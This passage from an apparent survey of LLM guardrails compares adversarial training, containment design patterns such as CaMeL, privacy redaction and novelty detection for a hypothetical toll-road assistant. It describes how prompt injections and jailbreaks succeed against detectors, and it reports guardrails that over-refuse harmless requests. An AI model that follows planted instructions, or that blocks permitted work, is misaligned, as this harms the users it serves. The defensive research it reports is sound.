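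Mo and colleagues also introduced the five fields one at a time. When they retrained a single guardrail on each new field, its performance declined, especially at naming categories. RouteGuard's performance declined less because its old specialists did not change.

However, this comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage, because its router trained on 20% of the data from every field to learn where to send the new cases, while the single guardrails trained only on the newest field. A fairer test would have let the single guardrails replay 20% of the old data too. The replay results on general tasks suggest that this could have prevented much of their forgetting. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that RouteGuard still needs old data.

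The router is also a single point of failure. If it misclassifies a gambling request as ordinary conversation, the request isn't sent to any specialist, however well the gambling specialist works. Freezing the specialists preserves their skills, but each router update could still cause forgetting.

### Training against an automated adversary

SESG responds after a threat has appeared. Qi and colleagues try to prepare the guardrail in advance by training it against an adversarial program that keeps generating new ways to disguise prompts. Their guardrail, DARWIN-Guard, starts from Qwen3Guard-8B and is trained for 20 rounds. In each round, the adversary disguises both harmful and harmless prompts in ways that the current guardrail tends to misjudge. Another model discards any prompt whose meaning or correct label has changed, and the guardrail trains on the rest.

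Each round uses only 500 examples: 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in disguise, and the same number of each in plain form. The training cost gives equal weight to both forms:

L = L_disguised + L_plain

The plain prompts help preserve the guardrail's performance on ordinary messages. This matters because each round continues from the previous version, whereas SESG starts again from the base model.

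Qi and colleagues measured average recall on nine public sets of harmful prompts. To find out whether the changing adversary mattered, they also trained other versions with the same number of examples:

| Training method | Average recall |
|---|---:|
| None beyond the original Qwen3Guard | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of disguised examples | 89.6% |
| New examples each round from an unchanging adversary | 90.3% to 92.5% |
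| An adversary that changes but ignores the guardrail's responses | 91.7% |
| An adversary that changes in response to the guardrail | 95.0% |

About half of the ten-point improvement came from the fixed set of disguises, which is much simpler to run. The rest required an adversary that kept attacking the latest guardrail. DARWIN-Guard allowed nearly all ordinary questions but refused one in five harmless requests on the harder test mentioned earlier.

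The researchers ran these evaluations themselves, on public benchmarks rather than a company's traffic. They also held back whole families of attack from training. The share of these attacks that got past the guardrail fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end, so training had improved its detection of unfamiliar disguises. The test prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adjust them after each refusal would probably succeed more often.

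This kind of adversary also varies only the form of a request. Its harmful prompts come from an existing dataset, so it would not have revealed that Sangfor's guardrail was failing to catch gambling. A company would still need people or customers to notice new kinds of harm.

More rounds may bring smaller gains. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates to an attacker with four updates to a guardrail. The attacker's success rate, averaged over all its versions, fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after the second. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so they don't show how the guardrail would perform on new ones. Even on these cases, each later version of the attacker succeeded 36% to 39% of the time against the guardrail it had just trained to beat.

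## The case for limiting what an assistant can do

Some attacks will get past a guardrail no matter how often a company retrains it. Supporters of the fifth view therefore try to build the application so that a missed attack can do little damage.

Some designs limit what an assistant can do, rather than relying on detection, because detectors miss some attacks. AdaptiveGuard, for example, has a recall of 95.5%. If each attempt had an independent 4.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a service can suspend an account after a few blocked messages. But published detection defences have often failed when attackers adapted to them, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale testing in which adaptive attackers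 had some success against every frontier model.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, agree that detectors make attacks harder but can't be guaranteed to stop them all. They propose the stricter principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action.

### OWASP's 2026 list

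Throughout its list of leading risks, OWASP now advises planning for a model that someone has fooled. In the announcement of the 2026 edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do" (OWASP, 2026).

*Excessive agency*, the risk most relevant to this view, rose from sixth place to third. It covers the damage an assistant can do because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. OWASP recommends fewer, simpler tools and narrower permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

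Practitioners' votes made up about 75% of OWASP's 2026 ranking of LLM risks, and data from 7,714 incidents made up about 25%, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. The ranking is therefore mostly expert opinion about which risks matter. It can't show how well containment works, because that requires experiments.

### Five limits on a toll-road assistant

Suppose a future toll-road assistant can look up trips, order replacement tags, change contact details and take payments. An attacker has altered a support page so that a $5 toll appears as $50.

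*Least privilege* means giving the assistant only the access it needs. It might be able to send a new tag only to the address on file. The tool itself has to enforce the limit. If only the assistant's hidden instructions cap refunds at $20, an attacker who overrides those instructions also removes the cap. OWASP warns against relying on hidden instructions alone for authorization, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. If the payment tool takes every amount from the billing system, the altered page can still make the assistant quote $50 but can't make it charge $50.

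Identity checks belong in ordinary code. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, recommends that the systems behind the assistant check every request against security policies, rather than letting the LLM decide what is allowed. When a driver logs in, the website records her account number, and the trip-lookup tool uses that number whatever the model requests. The code ignores any typed claim to be a supervisor. These checks protect other customers' accounts but have no effect on the false fee, since the driver who asks about it is entitled to an answer.

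Developers can also separate trusted instructions from retrieved text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* warns that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference. In one such design, one model chooses actions without reading the documents, and another reads the documents but can't act. An instruction hidden in a support page then can't start a payment. The $50 toll still reaches the answer, however, because it is a false fact and contains no instruction.

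Of these limits, only restricting who may edit the document store directly addresses the false fee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that retrieves only internal documents. They judge the risk of planted text to be low, partly because the company can probably trace it to an employee. They suggest using an injection detector to screen a store that is too large to check by hand. A toll company could also require a second person to approve any price change. A dishonest employee, a stolen staff login or a typing mistake that both people overlook could still introduce a false fee.

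The store needs limits on reading as well as editing. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP advises checking access rights before retrieval so that a search never returns documents the customer isn't allowed to see.

The last limit is *confirmation* before a payment or account change. OWASP recommends building the approval step into the tool that performs the action. If the confirmation screen takes its figures from the billing system, a driver who was told the fee was $50 will see $5 and may notice the discrepancy. If the model writes the screen, the false fee could appear there too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, which is a reason to save confirmation for actions that matter.

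Together, the five limits would prevent the planted fee from leading to a $50 charge through the assistant. If the altered page also gave false payment instructions, the limits would not protect a driver who followed them outside the website, where no confirmation screen would appear.

### Six ways to separate text from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, which developers can combine. Each leaves an attacker some influence:

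| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading untrusted data. | Change the content of a step, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Make the answer for one document wrong |
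| Dual LLM | One model uses tools. Another reads untrusted text and stores its results where the first can pass them on without reading them. | Change the stored results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data. | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the customer's message before the model writes the reply. | Influence the search that the system made from the message |

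The action selector brings back much of Linkt's old menu. Drivers can ask in their own words, but the assistant can take only the actions its designers listed. If a driver has a legitimate problem that nobody foresaw, the assistant can't help her.

Context minimisation might have helped the chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. The system would turn the customer's message into a database search for current offers, remove the message, and then have the model describe the results. The model would no longer have the customer's demand for a discount in its context when it wrote the reply.

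Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns by reasoning through ten applications, including the furniture chatbot. This makes clear what each design should prevent, but a developer also needs to know how much useful work the design blocks.

### The measured cost of CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a Python program that sets out the steps.
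2. The program calls the tools. When it needs to interpret untrusted text, it sends the text to a second model that has no tools.
3. A special interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against the operator's security policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

If a driver asks to have her March trips emailed to her, the program might look up the trips, format them and send them to her registered address. Text hidden in a trip record could change the email's contents, but it couldn't add another step to the program.

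Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several specialised agents. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

This is difficult partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance. A toll assistant that mostly answers questions would probably lose less, because its tasks have fewer steps.

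They measured security on MultiAgentDojo, their own adaptation of an existing benchmark, with 949 attack cases for each model and setup:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
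| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of CaMeL's security benefit went to two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the attacks tested, and that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. A company using a recent model therefore has to weigh a measurable loss of usefulness against protection from attacks that the benchmark may not contain.

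In the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. The researchers' extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. A toll assistant that passed requests to a separate billing agent would need the same separation.

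These experiments used no security policies, so they tested only whether untrusted text could change the sequence of actions. Policies would also protect the data used in each action, but they could block more legitimate work.

### False answers and private data

Critics of relying on design limits point out that an assistant can do harm without using tools. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger using only text. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh on OWASP's 2026 list, and OWASP says it is one of the most common threats in the incident record, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

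Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider keeping the furniture chatbot on topic the largest difficulty, because a screenshot of one absurd or offensive answer can damage the company's reputation. A classifier could reject messages on other subjects, but it might let through a message that combines a question about sofas with an unrelated request. A classifier is also a detector, so it has the weaknesses that design limits were meant to avoid.

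A stricter design allows the assistant only to quote existing text. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing only extracts from the official leaflet. The chatbot then can't invent a statement, although a user might still manipulate it into leaving out a relevant warning. A toll assistant could likewise show only extracts from its support pages. It then couldn't make up a fee, but if someone had planted a false fee in those pages, the assistant would reproduce it exactly.

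Design limits also don't stop a customer from typing in her card number. The number reaches the model before any tool runs, though least privilege can restrict where the assistant sends it afterwards.

### Combining limits with guardrails

Design limits and guardrails reduce different parts of the expected loss:

expected loss = number of attacks × share missed × loss per missed attack

Suppose 1,000 people try to trick an assistant into giving them a refund, and the guardrail misses 4.5% of them. If each of the 45 successful attempts costs $200, the company loses $9,000. If the refund tool caps each refund at $20, the loss falls to $900. A guardrail that misses half as many attempts would then halve that to $450. A cap alone may not be enough, since an attacker can make many small claims.

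Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026). He says guardrails make bad outcomes less frequent but never eliminate them, whereas an agent can't leak a file it can't read. His company has a commercial interest in selling security, but the point about files holds for any system that enforces access rules outside the model.

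The two approaches can also work together when the assistant tries to act. Red Hat's *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions* recommends that the model only propose actions, while the surrounding software authorizes or blocks them. Riskier actions require confirmation or additional signals, and a guardrail's verdict could be one of them. For example, a suspicious conversation might trigger an extra identity check before an address change. If the guardrail was wrong, an honest driver would face a short delay instead of a refusal.

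The assistant still needs a guardrail on its plain-text answers. Checking prices against a fixed list would catch the planted $50 toll, provided the attacker couldn't also edit the list. Card numbers still need to be redacted from the input.

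## Whether accidental disclosure needs a different response from attack

A customer who pastes her card number into a toll assistant and an attacker who tries to override its instructions both send text that shouldn't reach the model unchanged. The simplest design uses one filter for both, which scores each message for risk and blocks anything above a threshold. This design is easy to test and doesn't require inferring the sender's intent. A guardrail that treats accidents and attacks differently would replace the card number and let the assistant answer the rest of the message, but block the override attempt entirely.

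Lin, Sun and Shroff's checksum analogy suggests that accidents and attacks need different detectors, because a checksum catches random noise but not deliberate changes. Accidents and attacks could still get the same response. Whether a flat refusal is good enough for accidents depends partly on how many messages it would block.

### How often people share private details

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories that users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. An LLM flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 users in the United States and four European countries. It found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges (one message and its reply).

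Very little of this information resembles a card number. The table shows some of the 20 categories that Zaman and Garimella used, with the last column calculated from their figures:

| Kind of information | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
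| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Many of these disclosures were probably intentional. Someone who wants career advice has to mention her job, and Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of conversations about job searches. Neither study asked people what they had meant to share, so we can't tell from the figures how many disclosures were accidental. A filter that blocked every personal detail would refuse about a third of the messages in the donated histories. Users of a toll assistant would disclose less about their moods and more about payments.

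The rate also depends on what researchers count. Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used histories from the same donors and found personal health data in 21.3% of conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's analysis, physical and mental health together made up about 5% of flagged messages. An average conversation contains about six user messages, any of which could mention health, and Zaman and Hoque also counted diet, exercise and sleep.

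People say they very rarely share their most sensitive data with chatbots. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Of those who used them at work, over 92% said they never entered bank details, passwords or passport numbers there. Yet the donated histories contain about 8,000 messages with account credentials. The survey respondents and the people who donated their histories live in different countries, and a few donors may account for many of those messages. Some people may also share credentials without noticing, which a survey can't detect.

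The clearest evidence of accidents comes from workplaces. In interviews on critical infrastructure for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), participants most often reported incidents in which staff uploaded their organisation's material to public AI tools. Many participants said employees didn't know what counted as sensitive.

### From entity recognition to context

Names and illnesses don't have a fixed format as card numbers do, so developers find them using *entity recognition*, in which a model learns from labelled text to mark each phrase that refers to a person, a place or another kind of entity. A keyword list would match both uses of "Chelsea" in "Chelsea paid the toll on her way to Chelsea" without distinguishing them. An entity recogniser can use the surrounding words to label the first as a person and the second as a place.

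Entity recognition finds personal details but doesn't determine whether the assistant needs them. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain from lifting heavy boxes. He mentions that he lives in Springfield and has two children, then asks how to reduce fatigue after long shifts. A conventional tool would mask his job, back pain, town and children, leaving the assistant little information to answer with. CAPID masks only the town and the children.

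CAPID treats a message as a context C, which contains personal details p₁ to pₙ, and a question Q. For each detail, a small model predicts its type and a relevance label:

r(pᵢ, Q) = 1 if the answer needs the detail, and 0 if it does not

The system keeps details labelled 1 and masks the rest. The label depends on the question, so the same detail can get a different label in another message. If the supervisor had asked for a physiotherapist nearby, the correct label for Springfield would be 1.

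No public dataset had suitable labels, so Ponomarenko and colleagues built one:

1. They listed 78 pairs of detail types, such as health and occupation. For each pair, an LLM proposed topics in which both would matter.
2. LLMs wrote a situation containing the relevant details, added unrelated facts about the same person and wrote a question.
3. They removed hints from the question. A question about tiredness caused by "ongoing treatment", for example, became one about tiredness in general.
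4. An LLM reworded the text, and five trained annotators corrected the labels.

The resulting dataset has 2,307 examples, 2,107 for training and 200 for testing. Answering required 56% of the health details and 52% of the occupations, but only 1% of the names and almost none of the 526 codes, the category for structured identifiers. A guardrail can therefore usually mask a card number without making the answer worse.

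Ponomarenko and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which a company can run on its own machines, and also tested it on 150 Reddit posts. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini and Microsoft's Presidio, a detection tool that does not judge relevance. Relevance accuracy counts only the details that a model found:

| Model | Details found, test set | Relevance accuracy, test set | Details found, Reddit | Relevance accuracy, Reddit |
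|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAPID's trained Llama | 96% | 93% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94% | 84% | 91% | 69% |
| Presidio | 44% | – | 50% | – |

Presidio's scores are low partly because it covers fewer types of information. On Reddit, the trained Llama judged relevance better than GPT-4.1-mini but missed about a fifth of the details, twice as many as GPT-4.1-mini did. For a privacy tool, a missed detail is usually worse than an unnecessary mask. However, using GPT-4.1-mini would send the unmasked message to an outside company, which CAPID is meant to avoid.

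The trained Llama also failed to correctly identify any of the codes in the Reddit posts, although GPT-4.1-mini found at least one. A company that adopted CAPID should therefore keep its fixed pattern for detecting card numbers.

To measure the benefit for users, the researchers had GPT-4 answer each question twice, once with every detected detail masked and once with only the irrelevant ones masked. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged the second answer better in 80% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. This is unsurprising, since the second version of the question always contains at least as much information. The comparison didn't measure the loss of privacy from the details left unmasked, which in the supervisor's case include a medical condition.

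A relevant detail may still be too sensitive to share. CAPID's labels have only two values, so they can't mark a detail as both relevant and risky. A company could add a rule that masks passwords and card numbers however relevant they seem, and could ask the customer before sharing health details.

Masking also leaves clues about the user in the remaining text. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described themselves, then had an LLM infer each user's country (F1 score of 86%) and gender (76%) from the rest. The LLM had access to months of messages, so a single question about a toll would reveal much less.

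### Where to intervene

A company can act at four points, and the later it acts, the more systems may already hold the data:

| Intervention | What may already hold the card number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before sending | The customer's device | The customer may ignore it |
| Redaction on the device | The customer's device | A small model may miss details |
| Redaction at the server | The company's server and trackers on the web page | It can't retrieve copies |
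| Deletion afterwards | The model's provider, logs and saved memories | The company has to find every copy |

Several research tools act before the message leaves the device. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT. The user can replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase, such as "a city in NY" for Yonkers. When the reply arrives, Rescriber restores the original details on the user's screen, while ChatGPT has only the placeholders.

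Twelve people tested Rescriber on invented prompts and on their own, and got a satisfactory answer in 49 of 58 attempts (84%). With their own prompts, they succeeded in 25 of 32 attempts (78%). In successful attempts, they removed an average of 4.1 details with a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, and 8.0 with GPT-4o. Yet their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a large difference, but the result also suggests that users often don't notice what a tool misses. When they did notice, some quickly lost trust in it.

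*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes the different approaches of CLEAR and Casper. CLEAR detects sensitive information, summarises the relevant privacy policies and explains what could go wrong if the user shares the information. Casper automatically replaces identifying details and warns about sensitive topics.

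Hadi Nezhad and colleagues also tested their own warning panel with ten computer science students. The students used a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, working with documents that contained invented personal details. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about privacy. In the first session, which had no panel, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, the panel appeared when a student tried to send a name, address, Social Security number or similar detail. It had options to remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one.

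When the ten students had the panel, three masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it, one sent everything unchanged and one hardly used the chatbot. Only one student looked for details the panel had not flagged, although four others noticed some or suspected there were more. A warning can thus lead people to rely on its list, even with a note, as there was here, that the list may be incomplete.

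Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice with the tasks may have contributed to the change. The details were also invented, so the students had less reason to protect them.

A companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), reports surveys of the same ten students. Before the sessions, three mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect privacy, and at least a week afterwards, all ten did. They had remembered the technique, but the surveys can't show whether they used it.

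These studies are small, but they suggest that software should redact a card number automatically, since the answer almost never depends on it and some people will ignore a warning. A warning makes more sense for an address or an illness, because the user may know better than the software whether that detail matters.

Redaction at the server is easier for a company to maintain, but it can come too late. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) examined the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. Nine sent users' exact prompts to outside analytics or advertising companies, and 21 sent conversation titles, which chatbots generate from the prompts. Much of this happened because tracking scripts read the text of the page, as they do on ordinary websites. If the server redacts the card number before generating a title, the title won't contain it, but a script in the browser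 could still read the original message.

Deletion is the weakest protection, because a chatbot may already have copied the information elsewhere. Zaman and Hoque examined the facts about users that ChatGPT had saved in its memory, and checked the message before each one for phrases such as "remember this". Over 95% of the entries followed a message with no such phrase. They also found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded a temporary symptom as a lasting diagnosis. Deleting the conversation would not be enough unless the company also deleted what its systems had derived from it. Deletion is still useful when every earlier check has missed something.

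### A card number in a refund request

Suppose a driver writes, "You charged me $50 for a $5 toll on Tuesday. My card is 4111 1111 1111 1111. Can I get a refund?" A guardrail that repairs accidents could handle her message like this:

1. Code in her browser recognises the card number, which passes the Luhn check, and replaces it with `[CARD]`.
2. A notice tells her, "We removed your card number. You don't need to send it here."
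3. The model receives her question with the placeholder, so it still has the date, the two amounts and the fact that she paid by card.
4. The assistant looks up Tuesday's trip through her login, confirms that the toll was $5 and explains how to claim the other $45.

Rescriber would restore the card number in any reply that mentioned it. Here the assistant can write "the card you paid with", so the number isn't displayed again.

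A blocking filter might instead reply, "I can't process this message because it contains sensitive information." If it also runs in her browser, it keeps the number from the model as well as redaction does. But the driver still has no answer about her $45, and she has to work out what to remove. She might try again with the number written in words, which a fixed pattern would miss. The user studies did not compare redaction with refusal, so there is no measure of how often this would happen.

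A refusal can make a careless customer look like an attacker if the customer tries to get around it. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, over a quarter of respondents had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Their reasons were divided about equally between entertainment, testing its limits and getting specific information. One explained that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. These were refusals in general, not responses to private data, but they give some reason to expect that customers who disclose data by accident would also try to get around a block.

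Redaction can't fix every accidental disclosure. If an employee uploads a confidential plan to a public chatbot, removing the names may leave everything that matters to a competitor. Redaction can also spoil the task. When Rescriber's users masked an average of 26 details in a table, ChatGPT's analysis became noticeably worse. In such cases the guardrail should block the message, explain the problem and direct the user to an approved tool where they can finish the work.

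### When an accident and an attack arrive together

Supporters of a single filter can point out that one message may contain both an accidental disclosure and an attack. Suppose the driver pastes an email that contains her card number and, unknown to her, a hidden instruction to the assistant. A system that must give the whole message one label will handle part of it badly. If it labels the message an accident, it redacts the number but lets the instruction through. It refuses the message if it chooses "attack", but may store the card number in its record of blocked messages.

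Two independent checks avoid this choice:

| | No attack found | Attack found |
|---|---|---|
| No card number | Answer | Refuse |
| Card number | Replace it, explain and answer | Replace it, then refuse |

Redaction should come before the attack check. It doesn't depend on the sender's intent, since a card number is as unnecessary in an attacker's message as in a customer's. The attack check can then examine the redacted text, which is exactly what the model would receive. Redacted content can no longer influence the model, and the card number stays out of the attack detector and its logs. In the driver's case, the attacker wrote the email, so the assistant could discard it and still answer the driver's question.

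An attacker can also pose as a careless customer by pasting a stolen card number, claiming it as his own and asking which address is on the account. Redaction gives him nothing as long as the assistant looks up accounts by login and never by a number in the chat. The redaction notice also must not reveal whether the card belongs to a customer. It can safely describe the text as resembling a card number, because anyone can run the Luhn check.

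The repair is safe to offer to everyone because it only removes information. It would become dangerous if the guardrail took a card number as a sign that the user meant no harm and relaxed its other checks, because attackers could then include one in every message.

Accidents and attacks can therefore share one service that receives each message, runs both checks and applies the company's policy, but the detectors need different thresholds. A false alarm from the card detector usually just replaces some of the customer's text with a placeholder, while one from the attack detector denies her an answer. The card detector can so flag doubtful cases more readily, which also suits Rescriber's users, who preferred catching everything to avoiding false alarms.

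The explanations should differ too. A customer who made a mistake benefits from knowing exactly which detail the guardrail removed, but the same precision would help an attacker work out which words to change. A refusal should therefore give only a general reason. It should also let the sender rephrase the request or contact staff, because some blocked senders will be honest customers.

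## Whether a guardrail can notice a threat it has never seen

An attack detector can block only the attacks it recognises, so a person or another system has to find the ones it misses. LiSA and SESG rely largely on people for this, so their guardrails adapt only after someone has encountered the threat, often because it has already done harm. Lattice searches for missed threats automatically, but finds only those that a general safety check already recognises.

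Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, might give an earlier warning. It measures how far an input lies from the guardrail's training data, so nobody has to describe the threat in advance. But it works only if new threats look unusual, and many unusual messages are harmless. For example, if Transurban introduced a new payment method, drivers' questions about it would also look unusual.

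A text can be new in its form or in its content. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls a change of form *background shift*. If a program learns to recognise praise in film reviews and then receives book reviews, "beautifully" still signals praise, but most of the words around it are different. *Semantic shift* is the appearance of a category that was absent from training. For a guardrail, a familiar harmful request in a new disguise is mainly background shift, while a new kind of harm is semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar distinction and groups adversarial changes to an input with changes of form.

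A detector can do well on one kind of shift and poorly on another. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) outperformed every competing method on background shift but did poorly on semantic shift.

### How AdaptiveGuard measures distance

AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, an old and very small language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe examples. They kept only prompts under 100 characters, because Transurban's customers usually write short messages.

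They also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to prepare the model for unusual inputs. These didn't teach it which prompts are unsafe. They affected a separate training cost, based on a quantity called energy:

s(x) = −log[exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

Here z_safe and z_unsafe are the model's raw scores for the two labels, and the formula omits a scaling constant. Energy is low when at least one score is high. The training loss rises if an ordinary prompt has high energy or a jailbreak has low energy, so training separates the two groups by energy.

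Once the model is in service, the novelty check has three steps:

1. It averages the model's internal activity over all the tokens in the prompt, which gives a vector f(x).
2. It calculates the distance from f(x) to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one, and keeps the smaller distance.
3. It flags the prompt as new if this distance exceeds a threshold, set so that 99% of the training prompts fall below it.

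The distance is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for how widely the training data vary:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

μ_c is the average for class c, safe or unsafe. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose there are only two features, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, and the class average is at (0, 0). The formula becomes

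d = √(x²/4 + y²/1)

The point (6, 0) has a distance of √(36/4) = 3.0, and the point (2, 3) has a distance of √(4/4 + 9/1) = 3.16. The second distance is larger even though (2, 3) is closer to the average in a straight line, at 3.6 units compared with 6. This is because ordinary prompts vary less in the second feature, so a value of 3 there is as unusual as a value of 6 in the first. With a threshold of 3.1, the check would flag only (2, 3).

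This correction can make a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Given one toxic text and one safe text, the toxic one was further from the safe average 73% of the time by ordinary distance and 94% by Mahalanobis distance.

### What AdaptiveGuard's tests left out

Yang and colleagues tested the novelty check on 1,050 jailbreaks (105 of each of ten types) and 954 ordinary prompts. It reached an F1 of 96.1%, higher than three other novelty measures. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it wrongly flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

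At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber detected jailbreaks in a live service. If 10,000 messages arrived in a day and ten were new jailbreaks, the check would flag nine or ten jailbreaks and about 350 ordinary messages. Each flagged input triggers an update to the guardrail, and the paper doesn't explain how a live system would decide whether that input was harmful. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak.

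The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix of weights W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 768 by 768 weight matrix contains about 590,000 numbers. At the size Yang and colleagues chose, B and A together contain about 49,000, and only these change during an update, which takes 0.6 seconds.

The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard one jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best success rate after a median of two updates, though the slowest type took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of four. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the larger Llama Guard. When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, its F1 was also 80%.

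These updates used only the 992 attacks that the novelty check had already caught. That is 94.5% of the total, slightly below the reported recall of 95.5%. The other 58 appear in neither the update data nor the update test. They were probably the attacks that looked most ordinary, and a live system could not learn from them. The result therefore shows how fast AdaptiveGuard learns after detection, but not what share of a new threat it would eventually stop.

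In another experiment, a single guardrail learned all ten attack types in turn and blocked every test prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that it also retains what it learned about earlier attacks. But they describe testing each type only right after the updates on that type, so the experiment doesn't establish that the guardrail still blocks earlier types after learning later ones.

The most serious omission is that neither test included unfamiliar but harmless inputs. The 954 ordinary prompts came from the same public collection as the training data, so a guardrail that had learned to refuse anything unusual would have passed both tests. For example, one of the ten attack types was in Zulu, so the guardrail's training included harmful Zulu prompts but no harmless ones. Nobody checked whether it would still let a driver ask in Zulu how to pay a toll. Qi and colleagues' guardrail did become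 far stricter with harmless requests when its training prompts were all harmful.

The jailbreaks may also have been easier to detect than truly new ones. Many jailbreak templates are far longer than 100 characters, so the check could have relied partly on length. Some of the ten types are well-known templates, and the paper doesn't report checking whether the 17,176 training prompts included similar ones.

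### Nearest neighbours and clusters

Sangfor's SESG uses novelty detection to look for new kinds of harm. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection too unreliable for new disguises, which the security team collects itself. For each conversation x, an embedding model produces a vector φ(x). The novelty score is the average distance to the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

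The sum covers those ten examples, x′. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, so a conversation scores 0.1 if its average cosine with the ten examples is 0.9, and 0.4 if the average is 0.6.

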